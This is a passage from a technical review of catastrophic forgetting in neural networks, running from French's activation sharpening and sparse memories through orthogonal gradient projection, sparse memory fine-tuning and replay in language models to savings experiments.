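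Masip and colleagues then tried their scheme on a small vision transformer, a type of network now common in image recognition. They trained it on five tasks in turn, each with its own output layer and two categories of photograph (dogs and trucks, then cats and cars, and so on). A real network's features aren't known in advance, so they used a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that finds a shared set of features across several versions of a model. They then tracked the five most important features of each task.

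Accuracy on each task dropped as the network learned later ones. The features' overlap hardly changed in the second-to-last layer, but their lengths shrank. Many of the features important for the first task seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, which also appeared in later photographs. These features stayed active while their usefulness changed, much as they did in the small model's harmful cases.

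Masip and colleagues tested whether misalignment alone could explain the forgetting by building new output layers by hand from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely helped with the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. The test is limited because they built the new layers from the shrunken directions without amplifying the faded signals, and a properly trained readout might have recovered more. By their definition, fading without overlap shouldn't destroy a feature's capacity. When they repeated the experiment with one output layer shared by all the tasks, the features faded less and overlapped more, so the kind of damage seems to depend on how the tasks are set up.

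## Do sparse or orthogonal codes prevent the damage, and at what cost?

If overlapping keys cause interference, a network should forget less when its items' patterns overlap less. One way to reduce overlap is a sparse code, in which only a few units are active for each item. Most early networks had hidden activations between 0 and 1, and two such patterns have an inner product of zero only if no unit is active in both. Sparsity makes this more likely and gives each item something close to its own weights. The other way is to allow negative activations. Two patterns can then both use every unit and still be orthogonal, because the positive and negative products cancel. Items stored this way share all their weights and are separable only by direction.

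### Sharpening the hidden layer

Robert French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between distributed patterns. He measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller activation at each unit and averaging over the units. For example, (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. If no activation is negative, this overlap is zero exactly when the inner product is zero, though the two measures can differ otherwise.

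French's remedy, activation sharpening, adds an extra stage to each round of backpropagation:

1. Present an input and record the activation, A, of every hidden unit.
2. Choose the *k* most active hidden units and calculate a slightly higher activation for each, A + α(1 − A). For every other hidden unit, calculate a slightly lower one, A − αA. The constant α is the sharpening factor.
3. Treat the difference between the calculated and actual activations as an error, and use backpropagation to adjust the weights between the input and hidden layers.
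4. Run the input through the whole network again and train it on the correct output as usual.

With α = 0.2 and one unit to sharpen, hidden activations of (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) give targets of (0.68, 0.40, 0.32, 0.24). After many rounds, one unit is far more active than the rest. This protects old items because training barely changes the outgoing weights of nearly inactive units.

French tested this on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then a new one, after which French retested one of the original eleven. The network did very badly at first, so French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn the association. Over twenty runs, an ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53 (58 in the conference proceedings copy of the paper). With three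 units it rose to 175, and with four or five the benefit was gone (326 and 346).

The overlap among the eleven hidden patterns fell and rose in much the same way, which makes this better evidence than a single comparison between a sharpened and an unsharpened network. But relearning time measures savings, so the result shows only that a sharpened network recovered the old answer sooner, not that it could still give that answer after learning the new one.

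The number of units to sharpen depends on the number of items. One active unit out of eight allows only eight distinct patterns, too few for eleven associations, while two active units allow 28. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives more combinations than there are items. Here that number is two, which also worked best. However, distinct patterns can still overlap. Eight units contain only four pairs with no unit in common, so some of the eleven items had to share units. A sparse code has to reuse its units more as items are added. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a report on a 1993 workshop, French conceded that sharpening was ineffective for large data sets because localized patterns left the hidden layer with too few possible representations.

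### Orthogonal codes that use every unit

Chris Kortge (1990) blamed interference on the learning rule and thought distributed storage itself was sound. Kortge's network, like Ratcliff's, learned to reproduce its input as its output. Given a new pattern, such a network reproduces some of it from what it has already learned. Kortge subtracted this output from the pattern and called the remainder the novelty vector. Kortge's learning rule changed weights in proportion to the novelty of each input instead of its activation, which reduced interference.

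For example, suppose a linear network has learned the pattern (1, 0) and now receives (0.6, 0.8). It reproduces the part that resembles the old pattern, (0.6, 0), so the novelty vector is (0, 0.8), which is orthogonal to (1, 0). Changing the weights along this vector doesn't affect the network's output for the old pattern. In general, a linear network that has fully learned its old patterns from zero weights will output the part of a new pattern that can be built by combining the old ones. The novelty vector is then the same harmless direction that one can calculate from the keys in a linear memory. But the rule needs an output that can be compared with the input, so it doesn't apply directly to a network that takes arithmetic problems and outputs answers.

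Another approach, used by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, is to replace the usual input values of 0 and 1 with −1 and 1. The patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have an inner product of 1, but in the new code they become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which are orthogonal. With zeros and ones, the inner product counts the inputs that are active in both patterns, so it can never be negative. In the new code, it is the number of inputs on which the patterns agree minus the number on which they differ, which averages zero for unrelated random patterns.

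French reports that this recoding significantly reduced catastrophic interference. It would have helped little with McCloskey and Cohen's addition problems, because 1+5 and 2+5 agree on 26 of their 28 inputs in either code. Recoding removes the overlap that the notation creates between unrelated items, but not the overlap between similar ones. There is also no general method for finding orthogonal input codes.

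French's next method, prototype biasing, aimed for hidden-layer patterns that were distributed but well separated. A second network learns a prototype hidden pattern for each correct output. Training pulls each new item's hidden pattern towards its prototype and pushes it away from the previous item's hidden pattern. The size of this push depends on how much the two correct outputs differ. This is sensible when the number of patterns is limited, since items with the same answer can safely keep similar ones. French reported a significant decrease in forgetting.

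### Memories designed to keep items apart

Some models have low overlap by design. The hidden layer of ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, has one unit for each training example. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, treats an input as a point in a space whose dimensions might be size or brightness. In the simplest version, the activation of the hidden unit for example *j* is

exp(−c × the sum, over every dimension *i*, of aᵢ|hⱼᵢ − xᵢ|)

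where xᵢ is the input's position on dimension *i*, hⱼᵢ is the example's position, aᵢ is the attention the model gives that dimension, and c controls how quickly activation falls with distance. When c and the attention weights are 1, a unit at distance 1 from the input has an activation of 0.37, and a unit at distance 5 has an activation of 0.007. Learning about one example therefore hardly affects the weights that distant examples use.

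Kruschke states that ALCOVE avoids the catastrophic interference found in backpropagation networks, but his paper doesn't test this claim by training on one set of items and then another. The protection is also weakest for similar inputs with different answers, which is where McCloskey and Cohen found the damage. French points out that interference grows as the hidden units respond to a wider range of inputs. All items also share the attention weights, so a new task that shifts attention could disturb old answers even if the old and new items activate different hidden units.

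Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory (1988) stores each item across many locations, but only a small fraction of the total. A typical version has a million locations, each with a 1,000-bit address and 1,000 counters, one for each bit of a stored string. To store a 1,000-bit string, the system finds the thousand or so locations whose addresses differ from the string's address in at most 450 bits. At each of these locations, it adds one to the counter for every bit that is 1 and subtracts one from the counter for every bit that is 0. To read the string back, it adds up each bit's counters across the locations near the address, and reads a positive total as 1 and a negative total as 0.

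Each string uses about 0.1% of the locations, so two strings with unrelated addresses share only about one location on average. French reports that the memory works until it holds somewhat fewer than 100,000 strings, after which it loses old strings and cannot store new ones. With 100,000 strings, the average location would have helped store a hundred of them, so the memory is heavily superposed well before it fails. Recall still works because a string's thousand locations hold different mixtures of other strings, whose contributions largely cancel when summed. A code can therefore be sparse enough to prevent most interference even if no item has a location to itself.

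### Does less overlap mean worse generalization?

French wrote in 1991 that there was an inevitable trade-off between preventing interference and generalizing. A look-up table never suffers interference but gives no output for an input that isn't in it, whereas a fully distributed network generalizes well but forgets catastrophically. French hoped that partly distributed codes would be a tolerable compromise. The argument is plausible, because overlap between representations also lets a network apply what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas.

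Sharkey and Sharkey (1995), among others, found that networks with sparse hidden patterns generalized less well to new examples and were worse at discriminating between inputs. Lewandowsky disagreed, at least in part. According to French's workshop report, Lewandowsky's simulations showed that partly distributed codes could significantly reduce interference without weakening generalization, as long as the method left the hidden units' response to inputs basically unchanged. Sharpening met this condition. Generalization did get worse in models that reduced interference by narrowing the range of inputs that fixed hidden units respond to, as ALCOVE can.

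The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An ordinary hidden unit responds to a broad region of inputs, so even a sharpened network usually has some active units for a new input. If each unit responds only near one training example, an unfamiliar input may activate almost nothing. The loss in generalization also depends on which overlap is removed. Separating items that need different answers does little harm, but separating chimpanzees from gorillas stops the network from using what it learned about one to make a useful guess about the other. The workshop report gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how often a network reduces interference without generalizing worse.

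### Confining updates to unused directions

More recent work on orthogonality usually restricts the weight changes instead of altering the network's activity patterns. In an ordinary layer, each training step adjusts the weights along the activity patterns of the new material, so it changes old outputs if the old material also produces activity in those directions. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) remove the part of each step that would change old outputs.

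Their method trains the network on its first task in the usual way, then passes a sample of the task's data through it and records the activity entering each layer. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions that account for most of this activity. If the columns of a matrix M hold these directions, then during the next task the method replaces each gradient **g** with

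**g** − **g**MMᵀ

which has no component along any of them. After each task, it adds that task's main directions to M.

In the two-weight network that forgot item 1, the old key was (1, 0) and the new one was (0.6, 0.8). Removing the old direction from the update leaves (0, 0.8), and repeated steps along it take the weights from (1, 0) to (1, −2), which give the correct output for both items. In a deeper network, if the first layer's response to old inputs doesn't change, the second layer receives the same keys as before, and so on through the later layers. The protection is only approximate in practice because the method ignores weaker directions in the old activity.

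*Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (2018) had already introduced a similar projection, built up from old inputs during training. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) instead keeps updates orthogonal to the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples. This protects those outputs directly, but only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights change.

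Later tasks cannot use the directions protected for earlier ones. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out that new tasks have to fit into successively smaller spaces, that later training can no longer improve performance on old tasks, and that methods that protect directions struggle or break down when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, uses Welch's bound to show that if *m* tasks have one update direction each, and these directions span only *q* dimensions, with *m* greater than *q*, the average squared overlap between two directions is at least (m − q)/(q(m − 1)). For three tasks in two dimensions, this minimum is 1/4, which three lines set 60° apart achieve.

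Large language models have many dimensions, so they may be far from the limit. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune them, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each matrix, built as the product of two much thinner matrices. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) describes an earlier variant, O-LoRA, which adds a penalty to keep the input directions of each new correction orthogonal to those of previous ones. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) adjusts the model's full weight matrices but steers new learning into directions they use only weakly.

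*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with a method called Subspace Tuning. Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix connects them. Subspace Tuning removes the part of every update that involves any of the strongest 99% of input or output directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves a 41 by 41 block of adjustable numbers, about 0.01% of the original count. The method computes the protected directions from the weights alone, so it needs no old data.

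Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of the open language model Qwen3 on science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores by 30 to 40 points on tests of older abilities such as coding, mathematics and following instructions. With Subspace Tuning, the drop was smaller in larger models, falling to about one point in those with 8 billion weights or more, and the models learned the new task at least as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. The result fits Peng and colleagues' finding that ordinary training concentrates its changes in the directions to which old tasks are most sensitive.

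Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can turn a harmless gradient into a harmful step. When Chavan and colleagues projected only the gradient in a small test, 69% of the resulting weight change still fell in protected directions. Projecting the final step prevented this. In one comparison, *Sculpting Subspaces* and a LoRA-based method, both run with their official settings, lost 18 to 26 points of older ability, while the strictest version of Subspace Tuning lost about one. A more flexible version, which recalculates the protected directions every ten steps, learned new tasks better but lost three to five more points of older ability. Chavan and colleagues note that they had not fully tuned the learning rates, so the size of the advantage could change.

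### Training only a few memory slots

The memory layer is a modern counterpart of sparse coding. It replaces part of a language model with a large table of keys and values. For each token, the layer compares the current activity with the keys, picks the few that match best, and returns a weighted sum of their values. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) put a table of a million slots into a model with 1.3 billion weights. The layer does four separate look-ups for every token, each selecting 32 slots.

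Sparse access alone did not prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new material used, the model still lost old knowledge, probably because some of those slots help with grammar or other general work. They therefore trained only the slots that were unusually specific to the new material. Their score for a slot, borrowed from document search, multiplies its share of the look-ups in the current batch by

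log((number of background batches + 1) ÷ (number of background batches that use the slot + 1))

where the background batches are samples of ordinary text. A slot that almost all text uses gets a score near zero, so training leaves it alone.

Lin and colleagues taught the model a thousand trivia facts one after another, using several paraphrases of each, and then tested it on a different set of factual questions. Its score on these questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but only 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which trained at most 500 slots at a time. The sparse method also taught the model at least as many of the new facts. They used a different optimizer for the sparse method because it worked best there, but the model still forgot less with the sparse method when all three methods used the same optimizer.

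They also looked for the slots that a fact depends on by finding those the model used both for every paraphrase and when answering the question. A fact typically had 100 to 500 such slots, and training far fewer often sufficed. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* (Vienna), the model used the same 169 slots each time and needed training on only 25. Such a fact can be roughly located, unlike a sum in McCloskey and Cohen's network. But those slots aren't reserved for one fact, and the rest of the model still has to produce the right key and interpret the value.

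Later tests found a clearer cost. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced parts of an existing model, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion weights, with memory layers. Sparse training again forgot less than full fine-tuning, though the best rule for choosing slots varied with the task. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, kept the original layers of the same model and added memory alongside them. They then trained it on medical exam questions with four options each:

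| Results from Gupta and colleagues | Medical questions correct | General trivia correct | Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory preserved old knowledge almost perfectly but improved only about half as much on the new task, so some of its advantage may come from learning less. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the original layers instead of adding to them, the model lost 5 to 8 points on general trivia and gained about one point on the medical questions.

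Wu studied a much larger table, which was part of a language model from the start. The model has 320 million memory rows and uses the last two or three tokens to choose which to read. Wu taught it to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, changing only the rows that each language's training examples used. This barely affected the model's performance on mathematics and code. An input that reads no altered rows is guaranteed to produce the same output as before.

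The languages still interfered with one another. The model's loss on earlier languages rose by 0.305 on average, about the same as with a single LoRA correction trained on all seven in turn (0.300). Training a new LoRA correction for each language and merging it into the model raised the loss by only 0.157. Each language used at least 51,000 rows and shared only 1,277 to 4,911 of them with earlier languages. Some of the shared rows, such as those for the fixed wording of the prompt, probably matter to nearly every question. Wu used only one random seed, but the outcome is much what French's account would predict, since sparse storage protected whatever used different rows but didn't stop interference in the shared ones.

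### Adding an item and changing one

These codes, learning rules and memory tables all reduce forgetting, and they have little in common except that they reduce overlap. This is good evidence that overlap causes the damage, but weaker evidence about how an ordinary network stores knowledge. A model with a memory layer keeps facts in identifiable slots because its designers built them in, and a sharpened network has sparse patterns because an extra training step produced them.

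Projection methods bear more directly on ordinary networks. Chavan and colleagues started with language models trained in the usual way and restricted only the new updates. The models evidently had room for a new skill in directions that left their old skills nearly intact, so the new skill was separable by direction from the old skills as a group. This doesn't show that the old skills were separable from each other, because protecting them all at once doesn't require distinguishing between them.

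The difference shows up even in a linear memory. Suppose it holds three items with the keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). A fourth item with the key (0, 0, 1) is orthogonal to all of them, so the memory can learn it without changing the outputs for the first three. But each of the original keys is a linear combination of the other two, so no change to the weights can alter the output for just one of them.

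## Can shared weights keep old knowledge while learning new?

Several memory systems store all their items in the same weights without abruptly losing old ones, so sharing weights is not enough to cause catastrophic interference. Three well-known examples date from 1982, seven years before McCloskey and Cohen's experiments.

### Memories that only add

The psychologist Janet Metcalfe's model CHARM keeps everything it learns in a single row of numbers, called a trace. Each item is a list of features whose values average zero. Metcalfe, in *Composite Holographic Associative Recall Model (CHARM) and Blended Memories in Eyewitness Testimony*, associates two items F and G by convolution, which multiplies every feature of F by every feature of G and adds together the products whose positions have the same sum. The model then adds the result to the trace:

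T = F∗G + H∗I + J∗K + …

To recall what went with F, CHARM correlates F with the trace, which roughly reverses convolution. The result is G, scaled by the inner product of F with itself, plus some of F and some noise from the other pairs. The model then picks the known item that best matches the result. Kato and Caplan (2017) group CHARM with TODAM, Bennet Murdock's 1982 convolution model, and distinguish both from memory models that add up matrices.

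Old items in these models fade gradually as new ones arrive. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, attributes this partly to the models' codes, which make unrelated items nearly orthogonal. Two unrelated items of length 1 with 63 features each, as in Metcalfe's simulations, typically overlap by about 1/√63, or 0.13. The overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so much of the noise cancels. The remaining noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so each new pair does little harm.

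The learning rule also affects how much old knowledge survives. A backpropagation network adjusts its weights to correct its current error, so when it learns a new answer to an old cue, it removes the old answer. CHARM instead adds the new pair to its trace, whatever the trace already contains. In the two-weight example, simple addition would have left recall of item 1 at 0.4 instead of 0.04, but recall of item 2 would have reached only −0.4 instead of −1.

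Metcalfe used CHARM to explain a puzzle about eyewitnesses. In a 1985 study by McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza, people saw slides of a repairman picking up a hammer, and some of them then read an account that called the tool a screwdriver. When the test offered a choice between hammer and screwdriver, 37% of the misled group chose correctly, compared with 72% of the others. But when the choice was between hammer and wrench, the misled group did almost as well as the others (72% compared with 75%). McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that the false information had not damaged the original memory.

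Metcalfe stored both pairs, man–hammer and man–screwdriver, in one trace with five irrelevant pairs. In a thousand runs with unrelated items, the model given the false screwdriver pair chose hammer over screwdriver 34% of the time, compared with 64% for a model not given that pair. It chose hammer over wrench 66% of the time, compared with 65% for the other model. The newer item could displace the older one as an answer without erasing it, even though both were stored in the same numbers.

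A Hopfield network also stores patterns by addition. Its units take the values +1 and −1, and the weight between two units is the number of stored patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of its weighted input. Each new pattern adds only a little noise to the old ones until the network reaches its capacity, about 14 random patterns per hundred units. Beyond that, as *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* notes, retrieval abruptly becomes impossible. Kanerva's sparse distributed memory has a similar limit. The patterns share their weights just as much below the limit as above it, so sharing alone can't explain the sudden failure.

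All these models use codes that keep overlap low. French's review left open whether every network that forgets gradually must separate its items in a similar way.

### Rehearsing old items

Another way to prevent forgetting is to change the training rather than the codes. In rehearsal, the network trains on a mixture of old and new items, as in McCloskey and Cohen's concurrent control, so it repairs any damage as it learns. Partial rehearsal can also help. French reports that Phil Hetherington presented a method at the 1993 workshop that substantially reduced interference by having a network keep practising its most recent items as it learned new ones.

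One objection to rehearsing old items is that they may no longer be available. French gives the example of his grandfather's kitchen table. He had not seen it for twenty years and had seen thousands of other tables since, yet he still remembered it clearly without external rehearsal.

Anthony Robins proposed a solution in 1995, called pseudorehearsal, in which the network generates its own practice material. Ans, Rousset and colleagues, in *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks*, describe the procedure:

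1. Train the network on the first set of items, then discard them.
2. Feed the network strings of random 0s and 1s and record its output for each. Every such input, paired with its output, is a pseudopattern.
3. Mix the pseudopatterns with the new items and train the network until it has learned the new items.
4. Test it on the first set.

The network no longer forgets the first set catastrophically. Its weights define a function from inputs to outputs, and the pseudopatterns are samples of that function, so training on them keeps the function roughly the same even if none of them resembles an old item.

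This method also preserves the network's responses to inputs it was never trained on, which can interfere with new learning. In a single-layer linear network, a pseudopattern for every independent input direction would fix all the weights. French warns that a network with too many pseudopatterns may fail to learn them together with the new patterns.

Better pseudopatterns reduce this problem. Ans and colleagues train their network to reproduce its input as well as to give the right answer. They then give it a random string and feed its reproduction back in as the next input, several times. The string drifts towards patterns that the network reproduces stably, and these reflect the old items more closely than random noise does. McCallum (2007), in *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, extended pseudorehearsal to Hopfield networks.

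In 1997, French and, independently, Ans and Rousset built versions with two networks. One learns new items while the other holds old knowledge. After each training step on a new item, the first network takes a step on a pseudopattern, which the second network produces from noise. Once the first network has learned the new item, it transfers its knowledge to the second, either through more pseudopatterns or, in one version of French's model, by copying its weights.

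Both networks still store many items in the same weights, yet they forget gradually. French found that this exchange also made the codes in long-term storage use fewer active units. Rehearsal may therefore produce some of the separation that activation sharpening imposes directly, so it does not answer the question French left open.

### Teaching a network about penguins

Pseudorehearsal with two networks drew on McClelland and colleagues' theory of why people have a separate system, centred on the hippocampus, for memories that eventually depend on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They based the theory on a simulation in which a network already trained on a subject had to learn an exception.

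The network, which the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed, learned facts about plants and animals. For example, given "robin" and "can", it had to activate "grow", "move" and "fly". Each concept had its own input unit, so the input didn't show that a robin was more like a canary than an oak. After 200 passes through the facts, the network's internal patterns separated plants from animals, and after 500 they also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. McClelland and colleagues then added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing it was, mixing this with the old facts. The network also gave the right answers about what sparrows have and can do, for the properties that robins and canaries share.

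They then taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. They used two schedules with the same starting weights and learning rate. In focused learning, they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the original training set.

Focused learning was much faster than interleaved learning, but as the network learned about the penguin, it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about robins and canaries got much worse, though its answers about fish improved slightly because the training data gave fish and penguins the same abilities. The interference was milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment but far greater than under interleaving, which hardly disturbed the old answers. With enough interleaved practice, the network could learn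 the penguin facts well.

McClelland and colleagues argue that slow learning is useful even apart from interference. They illustrate this with a rule in which a weight *w* tracks how two units' activations, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, vary together:

Δw = ε(aᵢaⱼ − w)

If the learning rate ε is 1, each experience replaces the weight's previous value. If ε is small, the weight becomes a running average over many experiences, which is a better estimate of what is generally true. A network that must find the structure common to thousands of experiences should therefore change only slightly in response to each one.

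In their theory, the neocortex is this slow learner. The hippocampus quickly stores new experiences in a form that doesn't disturb existing knowledge, then reinstates them over time so the neocortex can interleave them with everything else. Using separate codes throughout the brain would also prevent interference, but the brain would then generalize less well.

The theory fits a pattern seen in amnesia, where damage to the hippocampus can erase recent memories while sparing old ones. In two experiments, rats that suffered such damage within a day of learning something performed at chance, while rats that suffered it later did much better. The later group's memories had apparently come to depend less on the hippocampus. This supports the idea of a gradual transfer, but not the claim that the brain transfers memories specifically to avoid catastrophic interference.

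French found the account incomplete. The neocortex can still lose its old knowledge, however slowly the hippocampus trains it, unless something keeps presenting that knowledge too. He intended his network's pseudopatterns to do this.

Training schedules also seem to matter in animals. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. The second change took them as long as the first, as if they had forgotten the original interval. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly, even after a long period with only one.

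### Starting with some knowledge

McCloskey and Cohen's networks started with random weights. In 1993, McRae and Hetherington instead first trained their networks on a large random sample of items from the same domain as the later test. When the networks then learned new sets one after another, the interference virtually disappeared.

The two explanations for this correspond to the two quantities in the one-step formula, error and overlap. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* suggests that in a regular domain, a network that has seen many examples already handles a new one fairly well. This keeps the error small, so the weights barely change. French's workshop report instead says that prior knowledge leads the network to give new items more orthogonal codes. Both could be true, since a network that has learned which distinctions matter may represent different items differently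 and also make smaller errors on them.

Hetherington, like the other speakers at the workshop, measured savings, so the pretrained networks may still have got old answers wrong right after the new training. Pretraining also relies on regularities in the domain, so it should help less with arbitrary pairs like the syllables and adjectives in McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment.

### Fifty models in one matrix

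Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, deliberately stored whole networks on top of one another. In the simplest version, each task has its own random string of +1s and −1s, called its context, with one entry for each input to a layer. Before an input **x** reaches the weights, the network multiplies it entry by entry by the current task's context:

**y** = W(**c**ₖ ⊙ **x**)

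This is equivalent to keeping a separate weight matrix for each task, flipping the signs of about half of each matrix's columns at random, and adding the matrices together. Flipping one task's columns again recovers its matrix, plus noise from the others. With K tasks and M inputs, the squared size of this noise relative to the signal is roughly proportional to (K − 1)/M. For fifty tasks, (K − 1)/M is 0.38 with 128 inputs and 0.02 with 2,048.

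Cheung and colleagues tested this by training networks on fifty tasks in succession. In each task, the network had to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different way. At the end of training, a standard network averaged 61.8% accuracy on the last ten tasks, while a network with contexts averaged 97.6%. When the network with contexts had 2,048 units in its hidden layers, its accuracy on the first task was virtually unchanged after training on the other 49. Every task used all the weights, and training on later tasks included no examples from earlier ones.

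McCloskey and Cohen's word-list network also had a context pattern, but on separate input units from the syllable. The overlap between two inputs was therefore their syllable overlap plus their context overlap, and a syllable on both lists always contributed its full overlap. Multiplying inputs by their context instead makes even identical inputs nearly orthogonal in different contexts.

The method depends on identifying the current task. In a test with gradually rotating pictures of clothes, Cheung and colleagues changed the context at every step instead of matching it to the task. The network still retained more than a standard one, but less than when its contexts followed the rotation more closely. The contexts also separate only whole tasks, not the facts within a task, which all share the same context.

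### Size, spare capacity and replay in language models

Language models are well suited to pseudorehearsal because they can generate realistic text, whereas Robins had to rely on random strings. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used this ability to study when fine-tuning causes forgetting. Their method adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × change in predictions on replayed text

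They measure the change in predictions with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token. The constant λ determines how strongly training penalizes such changes.

In the simplest test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse their digits, sort their digits, and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on each task collapsed as it learned the next ones. In another version, a frozen copy of the model generated examples before each new task. When the model trained on these examples along with the new task, its accuracy on the earlier tasks did not drop.

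They then trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but damaged its general ability. LoRA taught it less and caused more forgetting, so learning less does not always protect old knowledge. The penalty on changed predictions caused the least forgetting, and it worked as well with text the model had written itself as with the original training text.

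However, replay could not help a model that was already full. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Spanish, each with 6 million weights. One had previously trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. With replay, the first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could gain Spanish only by losing English. The usual control suggests that a model this small doesn't have enough capacity for both languages. Even when they trained one on both together until it stopped improving, it couldn't do well at both. McCloskey and Cohen's network, by contrast, could learn both of its tasks when trained on them together.

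Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same loss in their original training, though replay made more difference than size. Marek and colleagues attribute the effect of size to spare capacity, although they estimated capacity from model size and loss rather than measuring it directly.

The learning rate had a smaller and more complicated effect. In models with 6 million weights, a high rate in the original training and a low rate in fine-tuning both reduced forgetting. But the benefit of lowering the fine-tuning rate levelled off, because at very low rates the model takes more steps along nearly the same path through the space of weights. This may be another reason why changing the learning rate did little to reduce forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments. With replay, the models could learn quickly at a high rate and still forget little.

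The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced varied text resembling its original training data, including a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested it on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they applied it to the model's own text or to another model's training data. Training the model to predict that other data in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model then had to learn a second new body of text. Most of the other experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights and a single new task, so it is unclear how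 well spare capacity protects a very large model through many rounds of fine-tuning.

### One starting point, two outcomes

Focused and interleaved learning in the penguin simulation started from the same weights, so the network began both runs with its knowledge of robins stored in the same way. Focused learning spoiled that knowledge, while interleaved learning left it almost intact. The way the network stored the old facts can't explain this difference. The same is true when Marek and colleagues fine-tune one model with and without replay.

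In the focused run, training on penguins alone changed the answers about robins, so the two did not have completely separate weights, although the interleaved run alone could suggest that they did. Retention without any rehearsal doesn't prove separate storage either. The fifty digit tasks all used the same weights, and the network retained them because their contexts made their inputs nearly orthogonal. Finding out where a network stores something requires a different kind of test, such as removing hidden units, as Medler, Dawson and Kingstone did.

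Forgetting can be just as ambiguous when a network is full. A memory that gave every fact its own weights would also have to discard old facts to store new ones. It would lose a few facts completely and keep the rest intact, whereas a superposed memory would be more likely to lose some accuracy on many facts. Both outcomes could produce the same average loss on English text, so that average can't show which one occurred.

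## Is knowledge that disappears in fine-tuning gone from the weights?

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a narrower body of data. When a fine-tuned model gets a question wrong that it used to answer correctly, the knowledge it needs may be gone from its weights, or may still be there in a form that the question no longer retrieves. Researchers studying small networks in the 1980s found two ways to tell these cases apart, and both still influence research on language models.

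### Relearning the ones

Hetherington and Seidenberg tested the addition network for savings, the faster relearning of lost material. They trained it on the ones for 40 passes, then on the twos for 40 more, and then on the ones mixed with the threes, which it had never seen. If training on the twos had completely erased the ones, the network should have learned the ones and the threes at the same speed. Instead, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones over the first 25 passes. A fresh network learned the two sets equally fast, so the ones weren't simply easier.

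Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. The network did about as well on the threes over those first five passes, so much of the jump probably came from what it had retained about addition problems in general. The ones showed an advantage only over the longer run.

Savings show that the weights were better placed for relearning the ones than for learning the threes, but not how the network had stored the ones. A network that gave every problem its own weights, and lost half of those weights, would also relearn the old set faster than a new set. Retraining also supplies the right answers again, so it's hard to tell how much of each answer had survived and how much the network learned again.

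### Restoring memories without rehearsing them

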